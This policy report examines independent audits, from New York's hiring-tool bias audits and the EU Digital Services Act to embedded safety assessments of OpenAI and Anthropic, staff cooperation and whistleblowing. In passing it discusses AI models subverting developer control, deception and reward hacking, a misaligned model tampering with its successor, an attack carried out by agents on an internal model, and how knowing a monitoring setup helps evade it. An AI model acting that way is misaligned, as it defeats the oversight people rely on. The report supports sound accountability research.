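| Few employers posted reports | Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies | No |
| Employers withheld bad results | Risk of lawsuits, weak enforcement | No |
| Pooled figures hid differences between employers | The rules allow pooling without separate figures | No |
| Race or sex unknown | Incomplete records, with no limit in the rules | No |
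| Artificial test data | The rules allow it when real data are scarce | A little, but black-box tests with realistic applications would help more |
| Nobody could tell whether a tool had changed between audits | The rules don't require a version number | Yes, though a version number would be cheaper |

Auditors had a serious access problem, mostly with data. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's systems or training data. Because the law puts its obligations on employers, auditors may have little power to demand what they need from vendors. Access to a tool's internals would matter more if the law required auditors to answer harder questions, such as why the tool rejects one group more often or how to fix it.

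New York's experience shows that even a simple audit, which needs no secrets from the developer, fails when the organization being audited can decide whether to have one and whether anyone sees the result. It therefore provides little evidence against outside audits as a method.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies much less freedom to decide whether they need an audit. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each designated service to have an independent audit every year at its own expense. The list of designated services is public, so anyone can notice a missing report. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

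The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act and kept any promises it made under the Act's codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer the auditor's questions. Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets out how to do these audits, requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use.

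The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and then gives an overall opinion, which can be one of three:

- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

A negative conclusion on any single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails on one minor point can get the same overall opinion as one that fails on almost everything, so readers need to look at the conclusion on each obligation. If the auditor couldn't examine something or reach a conclusion on it (an accountant would call this a disclaimer), the auditor must explain why in the report.

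A positive conclusion also means different things for different rules. For example, Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of these systems that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can check compliance with Article 27 by comparing the terms with the system's documentation, and with Article 38 by testing whether the option works.

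Articles 34 and 35 are much harder to audit. They require a company to assess the systemic risks from its service, including its recommender system, and to take reasonable measures against them. The risks include harm to elections, children and users' mental health. The Act sets no numerical limit on harm, so the auditor has to judge whether the company's assessment was thorough and its measures were reasonable. A platform could deserve a positive conclusion under Articles 27 and 38 even if its recommendations did a great deal of damage.

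If the auditor's opinion is anything other than positive, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifying why it won't. It must publish this report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and details that could create security weaknesses or harm users, but it must send the full versions to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. The public can't check whether a redaction was justified, but a regulator can, unlike in METR's arrangements with AI developers.

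### Criticism of the European audits

*Addressing the regulatory gap* discusses the risk of "audit capture", in which companies use their market power to influence the auditors they hire. Very few platforms are large enough to need these audits, so losing one client could hurt an auditor badly.

The Act has rules against the most obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and it can't work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also can't sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the year before the audit or the year after it. But an auditor who hopes to keep a client for ten years still has some reason to avoid upsetting it.

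Evidence from outside researchers may be a better safeguard. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the platforms, so they can investigate questions that an auditor missed or treated gently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* argues for giving non-profits and investigative journalists similar access. It also contrasts the Digital Services Act with the EU's AI Act, which lets many developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance before sale and gives researchers no comparable right to data.

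Another objection is that the company can have some influence over how strict the audit criteria are. Under the delegated regulation, it gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise these and must reach its own conclusion, but where the Act is vague, as it is about systemic risk, the company's benchmark is likely to be the starting point. One reply is that the auditor must explain its methods, so outsiders can at least see a weak benchmark if nobody redacts it.

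### What readers learned, and what changed

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an audit is needed | The employer, in practice | The European Commission |
| What the auditor assesses | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with the Act's obligations |
| Pass mark | None | Positive, positive with comments or negative |
| Auditor's access | Not specified | All relevant data, premises, answers to questions |
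| What the public gets | A summary of the results | The audit report with redactions, and the company's response |
| After a bad result | No further duty under this law | Carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so |

New York reports give readers numbers but no verdict. Readers can recalculate the ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues were able to combine 116 audits into a dataset and find errors that the auditors had missed. European reports give a verdict from an auditor who saw far more, but readers have to trust that auditor's judgement. The European design seems clearly better at ensuring that audits happen and that companies respond to them. But these are requirements on paper, and they don't show how thoroughly the auditors looked.

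The European rules would be even better if they required fixed calculations like New York's for measurable risks, so that readers could compare platforms. New York would gain even more from a public list of covered employers and a single website for all their reports. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such a website, partly because employers often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same address.

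It's hard to say whether New York's audits made hiring fairer. There is no comparable set of public impact ratios from before the law, and Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, only 13 of which had a successor in 2024. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had complied by not using its tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. That may have protected some applicants in the city, but the employer didn't need to make the tools fairer.

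In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertisement archive and failure to give researchers access to data. The fine shows that the Act has consequences, but it is poor evidence that the audits do, because the Commission opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

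## What makes developers agree to an audit and act on it?

OpenAI agreed to bring outside assessors into its offices in late 2026, although no law required it to. A company that volunteers for an audit presumably expects to gain more than it risks. It can make that more likely by negotiating over what the auditor sees and publishes, which largely determines what readers learn.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which described the early state of the field. They recommended laws requiring companies to undergo independent audits against clear standards and disclose the key findings. Four years later, the developers of the most capable models still negotiate most of their audits privately.

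### What companies fear

Developers worry most visibly about trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But an employee who watches an evaluator also learns what the evaluator is looking for, and the ban would further limit the small number of people qualified to do this work.

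Security is a separate concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors. For example, a precise account of how a company monitors its models would help someone avoid the monitoring.

An audit can also create legal liability. Suppose an auditor tells a developer in March that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and in June someone follows that advice and is hurt. The victim's lawyers can use the March report to show that the developer knew. Without an audit, they would have to argue that the developer should have known, which is usually harder. The New York employers who paid for bias audits and then withheld the results may have feared something similar.

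The auditor's fee is probably a minor obstacle for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Staff time and delayed releases may cost more than the fee. A small company that sells hiring software could be unable to afford even the fee.

Companies also fear unfair comparisons. OpenAI points out that a model's score depends partly on the "harness", the setup that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. If one evaluator gives a model a good harness and another gives a rival model a poor one, the difference in scores may reflect the evaluators' choices more than the models' abilities. This objection is legitimate, but any developer could also raise it simply because it dislikes its score.

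### What they gain

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the benefits of external testing as validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots, increasing transparency and building trust. The Frontier Model Forum gave similar reasons in its 2025 guidance. Protecting against blind spots has practical value, since METR's questions about Anthropic's pilot report uncovered a mistake that the company's own staff seem to have missed.

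An audit can also help to win customers, as HireVue evidently hoped when it advertised one. A credible audit could lower a careful developer's insurance premiums, because an insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge both about the same. An audit could also help in court, since a company that promptly fixed a problem after being warned has evidence that it took reasonable care. The same report would hurt a company that ignored the warning, so fear of liability should mostly deter companies that don't expect to act on the findings.

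Evidence of how much customers, insurers and courts influenced the leading developers in 2026 is hard to find. Public and political credibility seems to have mattered more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access for outside evaluators after details of the Hugging Face attack became public and Anthropic made a similar promise. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI has also used such assessments to argue against government-led oversight. The company says the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations. An embedded assessment, in which evaluators work on the developer's premises with negotiated access, helps OpenAI in that debate whatever it finds, as long as people consider it independent.

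### The pledges and the negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that, within a week, outside experts had responded with a letter setting conditions for such work, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI then published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. Its requests included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

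Reuters reported on 13 October that, in private negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its main sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks, but the companies' responses support part of the story. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cutting material from reports to protect confidential information.

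Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR has six evaluators there and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. This is an improvement on METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report earlier in the year, which Anthropic could have vetoed. It also suggests that an evaluator's terms depend on its bargaining power. METR is well known enough that a developer that fell out with it would have to explain why, and a new evaluator doesn't have that protection.

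An auditor with editorial independence can control every word of its conclusions and still be unable to publish the evidence for them. Both chief executives could therefore keep their promises of editorial independence while readers see very little of that evidence. A source told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

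### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. They would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
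- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It chooses its own priorities within the agreed access. The two sides have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some findings along the way.
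- Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, to see how well they capture those behaviours.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's assessment is described as written mainly for the developer's engineers, which makes it closer to consulting than to a third-party audit. It may still make the models safer.

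Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually clear list of terms:

| Subject | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Further access | Transluce can ask and OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused |
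| Payment | No fee; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Text of the report | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI sees the report before release |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
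| Internal-only models | Transluce can't publish any results about them |
| Full report | Goes unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Disputes | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

Transluce's refusal to take a fee removes one reason to please OpenAI. It still has another, because it hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with deeper access, and the details are still open. The best protection in the table is the right to publish requests that OpenAI refuses, because it makes refusing embarrassing for OpenAI and tells readers what the assessors couldn't check.

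Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The claim that no standards exist is slightly generous to OpenAI, because the letter in September had proposed non-binding conditions.

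### Apollo's complaint

The dispute over access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still going on.

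Readers can compare both statements with OpenAI's November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (versions of a model saved partway through training), along with records from its monitoring systems and other evidence. The words "selected" and "first stage" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion to start small, but the announcement did refer to models in the plural. Apollo could learn very little from one part of one model's training about whether models had tried to subvert controls during internal use, one of the four claims it was supposed to assess.

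Nightingale's researchers concluded that the access was insufficient for those claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Talks were continuing in early December, so Apollo may still get more access.

Apollo was able to complain publicly partly because it had negotiated with OpenAI the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these as "meta-transparency" rights. Without them, readers might have received a favourable report in the spring and never learned how little it covered.

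### What each concession costs the reader

Almost every developer asks to see the report before publication. This lets the developer correct errors, but also argue about tone and prepare publicity before anyone else has read the findings. An auditor can reduce these problems by also publishing the earlier draft, as METR did with its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report.

Auditors should be wary of delaying publication so that a developer can fix a problem, though some problems justify it. If an auditor finds a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would put people at risk. But if the auditor finds that a company's safety argument is unsound, nobody can exploit that, and a delay only gives readers longer to rely on the bad argument. Security researchers commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.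 Without a deadline, a developer can block publication by never finishing the fix. For AI models even 90 days may be too long, since the developer may have replaced the model by then. A report published after the fix should still describe the original fault, or readers won't learn how often the developer makes such mistakes.

Redaction can be fairly harmless. Anthropic removed five passages from the published version of its Opus 4.6 risk report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Its minor objection was that one passage marked as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

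Apollo's terms allow redactions that would hurt readers more. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion if that evidence is confidential, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A reader would then know that a gap exists and roughly how much it matters, but would have to trust Apollo on the rest.

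Limits on scope probably harm readers the most. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents ran on an internal research model. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor who had discovered those agents' behaviour beforehand could have told OpenAI's board committee but not the public. This restriction is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because an auditor could describe a dangerous tendency without revealing how OpenAI built the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before any customer uses it, for instance by tampering with its successor.

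*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls for a "safe harbour" for researchers, meaning protection from legal consequences. Many developers' terms of service forbid the kinds of tests that safety research requires, so a researcher who runs them risks a lawsuit or a suspended account. Readers lose almost nothing when a developer promises not to punish good-faith research, and they gain more independent evidence.

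Companies want a safe harbour for themselves, and how much it withholds from readers depends on its design. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers one for pollution. If a company discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and promptly corrects it, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine, while still recovering any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Some US states have gone further and let companies keep environmental audit reports out of court, which protects the company by hiding the evidence. Keeping an AI audit secret would defeat much of its purpose, but a policy like the agency's could reduce the fear of liability without hiding anything from regulators.

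### Why silence can hide a bad result

In theory, voluntary disclosure could work without any of these protections. Suppose developers' audit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and publishing is free. If only developers above 50 publish, readers will assume that a silent one scores about 25. A developer with a score of 40 then looks better if it publishes, so it does. This lowers the average score of those still silent, which leads more developers to publish. The process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developers with the lowest scores stay silent, and readers can infer that their scores are low.

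It depends on readers knowing that a result exists. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process stops early if some companies have nothing to disclose. Say that 75 of 100 developers have had an audit and 25 have not, and that readers can't tell which are which. The 25 audited developers with scores below about 33 can stay silent and hide among the 25 that never had an audit. The average quality of these 50 silent developers is

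(25 × 50 + 25 × 16.7) / 50 ≈ 33

so a developer with a score of 32 looks slightly better if it says nothing, and one with a score of 34 looks slightly better if it publishes. In general, if q is the share of developers with an audit, those that score below

100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

will stay silent. Even if 96% have had an audit, the threshold is still about 17. This also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. If they are less suspicious than that, or if publishing a mediocre score invites lawsuits, more developers will hide their results.

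The model is a simplification, but the problematic practices it describes are common. In its survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A reader can't tell from this which findings OpenAI considered irrelevant. Similarly, any company could have silently withdrawn from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

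Announcing an audit before it starts is therefore useful. Transluce and Apollo have said publicly that they intend to publish reports on OpenAI. If no report appears, people will ask what happened, and they won't mistake OpenAI for a company that was never assessed. An announcement also gives readers something to compare the final report with, though the audit's scope can still shrink after the announcement.

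### Do findings change what companies do?

The most direct evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers classified 179 findings as significant risks and looked for each company's response.

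For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little better, with documented use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

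Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the warnings. A developer may have fixed a flaw without crediting the person who found it, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, or it may have retired the model. The sample also omits findings that evaluators reported only privately, which companies may have been quicker to act on. The figure is best read as a measure of how rarely outsiders can confirm that an evaluation made a difference. For auditors who rely on published documents, a response they can't confirm is nearly as bad as none, because they can't tell which old problems still need checking.

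METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct and clarify its risk reports, but these were mostly changes to what the company wrote about its models. Adding a missing assumption to a report is much easier than retraining a model or postponing a release. If an outside review caused a leading developer to do either of those, it would be much stronger evidence that developers act on audits.

Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, looked beyond the leading AI developers. They compared audits by regulators, law firms, civil society groups, journalists, academics and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They attribute the difference partly to the audit's design and partly to the institutions around it. An accurate finding is often not enough if nobody has the power or motivation to act on it.

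The auditors in the best-known success had no access to source code. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* study tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found that they did worst on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three companies the study had named, IBM, Microsoft and Face++. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests that public naming helped, although this was not a randomised experiment and the named companies might have improved anyway.

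That audit had several advantages that a safety assessment of a leading model usually lacks. The finding was a simple number that anyone with the photographs could check, the companies could fix the problem without giving up much, and they had no say over publication. A finding that a model might subvert its developers is harder to verify and may be very expensive to act on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

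Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. The Digital Services Act already imposes a simple version of this, a duty to respond publicly to an auditor's recommendations. In Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, a committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings, but the terms Transluce published don't require the committee or the company to tell the public what they did about them.

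## What makes staff cooperate with auditors?

Executives agree to an audit, but other employees run the tests, write the system card and draft the answers to the auditor's questions. An auditor who can't see the code or the logs depends on what these employees choose to write down or mention, and often only they know what the documents omit.

In 2024, OpenAI's testers compressed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week despite complaints from employees, the Sun Journal reported. Someone who had only the test results could check every figure and still not know how rushed the work was. When Anthropic surveyed sixteen staff, it counted a missing reply as a "no". The person who hadn't replied could probably have corrected the risk report if anyone had shown them the sentence about the survey.

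### Why people hold back

An employee who tells an auditor about a mistake is often admitting their own or exposing a colleague's, and gains little personally if the audit goes well. Raising the problem inside the company isn't necessarily safe either. AIWI, which advises people who work at AI companies, cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Far more people may tell a manager than a regulator, though, so the figure doesn't show that telling a manager is riskier.

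Confidentiality agreements add to the fear. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, described an exit agreement that barred former OpenAI employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI responded that it had never taken anyone's shares. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and to release most former employees from it.

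OpenAI (2026) explains in a post about its policy on raising concerns that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The rule is ordinary, but an engineer in an interview has to decide on the spot which details are secret, and saying less is always safer.

Audits also take up employees' time, often just before a release. Outside evaluations range from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and the longer ones need more help from staff.

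Engineers may also doubt that an auditor will understand their work. Auditors can reduce this doubt by hiring people who have built or tested advanced models, but the field is small. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's safety staff included a founding member of Apollo Research and a former team leader at the UK's AISI. Such ties probably make conversations franker, but Bak-Coleman criticises ties of this kind as conflicts of interest.

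Evidence on how AI staff behave towards auditors is thin. The closest studies are about how engineers deal with ethical problems at work. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21. They found that even relatively powerful software engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, partly because of their own insecure circumstances and partly because of their employers' incentives. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* and found that companies' work on responsible AI was mostly reactive, prompted by things like press attention. Some staff may therefore welcome an auditor as a source of outside pressure. Neither study was about audits, and people who were too afraid to talk are presumably missing from both.

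Many staff at the leading developers seem willing to take a position on safety. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that 394 OpenAI employees signed. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person who told an auditor about a particular test.

### Interviews

How much an auditor learns from interviews depends on how many people they speak to and how candid those people are. Suppose three members of a 20-person team know about an unreported test result, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it if interviewed. The auditor picks interviewees at random.

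| People interviewed | Chance of hearing about it, at 50% candour | At 80% candour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 12% |
| 10 | 59% | 80% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 99% |

METR's single interview in Anthropic's 2025 pilot was therefore unlikely to uncover much. The table is also optimistic because it assumes the three people decide independently. If they all fear the same manager, they may all stay silent.

Interviewing the whole team also means the company can't tell who disclosed the problem just by checking who met the auditor. The auditor should also choose the interviewees, keep managers out of the room, and remove from the report any details that only one person could have known.

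OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, have rules for talking to employees. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. NPR reported that if someone not on the list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also ask to speak to other people. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. The access that Transluce lists for its pilot doesn't include interviews.

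These rules help OpenAI protect its secrets, but they leave employees who aren't on the list with no confidential way to reach Apollo. They also fall short of the employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and documents that GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes.

### Attestation

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI, called "attestation", before it can publish something it knows only from employees. This rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But asking for confirmation can expose the source if only two or three people knew the fact. An auditor could reduce this risk by asking for the underlying records instead, preferably along with records on several unrelated matters.

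Employees could also attest to the report's account of their own work. The engineer who ran a test would read the description of it and sign a statement that the description is accurate and omits nothing important. Many companies already do something similar in finance, where managers certify the figures from their own departments before the chief executive certifies the full accounts.

Signed attestations make it harder to claim later that nobody noticed an error. They also make blame more personal, so a nervous employee may sign whatever their manager expects. Attestation forms would work better if employees could add reservations that go straight to the auditor.

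### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

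Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

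Of the other two, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and checked with his managers. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard one of OpenAI's new models was to monitor.

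Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. Wang's case, as she describes it, has nothing to do with auditors, so it would be wrong to treat all three dismissals as punishment for helping METR.

If Korbak broke a clear rule, OpenAI could reassure its other employees by telling them what it was. If they can't tell what he did wrong, the cautious choice is to say as little as possible to any auditor, whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which seems reasonable either way.

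They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR, announcing it as an embedded assessor the following month, but Apollo's list of approved employees is the kind of restriction they feared. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the firings expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. The public facts don't show that OpenAI acted improperly, but it investigated and decided the case itself, and no outside body has published a review of the evidence.

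### What policy and law protect

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), forbids retaliation and gives staff an anonymous reporting line. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days and to give an update within 30 days of the report. Concerns about AI safety get a lighter review, which mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

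Employees may also report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI. The policy doesn't include private auditors in its examples of outside authorities, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It protects people who take part in "an investigation" but doesn't make clear whether that includes an outside audit.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026 and has a similar gap. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger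 from a catastrophic risk.

The law gives these employees a fairly strong position in court. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

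| Who the employee tells | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 | EU whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inside the company | Protected | Protected, if the person has the right authority | Protected |
| A public authority | Protected | Attorney general and federal authorities | Competent authorities |
| A private auditor | Not mentioned | Not listed | Perhaps, in limited circumstances |

The EU entry for private auditors is uncertain. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect public disclosure, including to civil society organisations, if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, the public is in imminent danger, or the employee reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A non-profit evaluator might count as a civil society organisation.

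Auditors mostly need to hear about ordinary problems, such as a badly designed test. An engineer who reports one to METR usually isn't reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, so whistleblower law would do little for them. A developer could fill this gap with a contract in which it authorises its staff to answer the auditor's questions, promises not to punish them for honest answers, and lets the auditor publish any breach of that promise.

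### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly like this:

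1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker reports a problem, often their own mistake.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, and may contact the person for more details.
3. NASA removes identifying details and returns the part of the form that bears the person's name, stamped as proof of the date.
4. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

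In return, the FAA will also normally waive the person's penalty if it later finds that they broke a rule, as long as they reported within 10 days, the violation was accidental and they had no other violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent one. This is strong evidence that many people will admit mistakes when the terms are right. It is weaker evidence that the reporting system made flying safer, because much else improved over the same decades. The number of reports also cannot show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to report.

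This would be difficult to copy in AI. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the government can promise not to take away. An AI engineer mainly fears losing a job, so the promise would have to come from the employer, or from a law that binds the employer. The reports would have to go to someone who is independent of both the developers and their regulators and has enough expertise to understand them.

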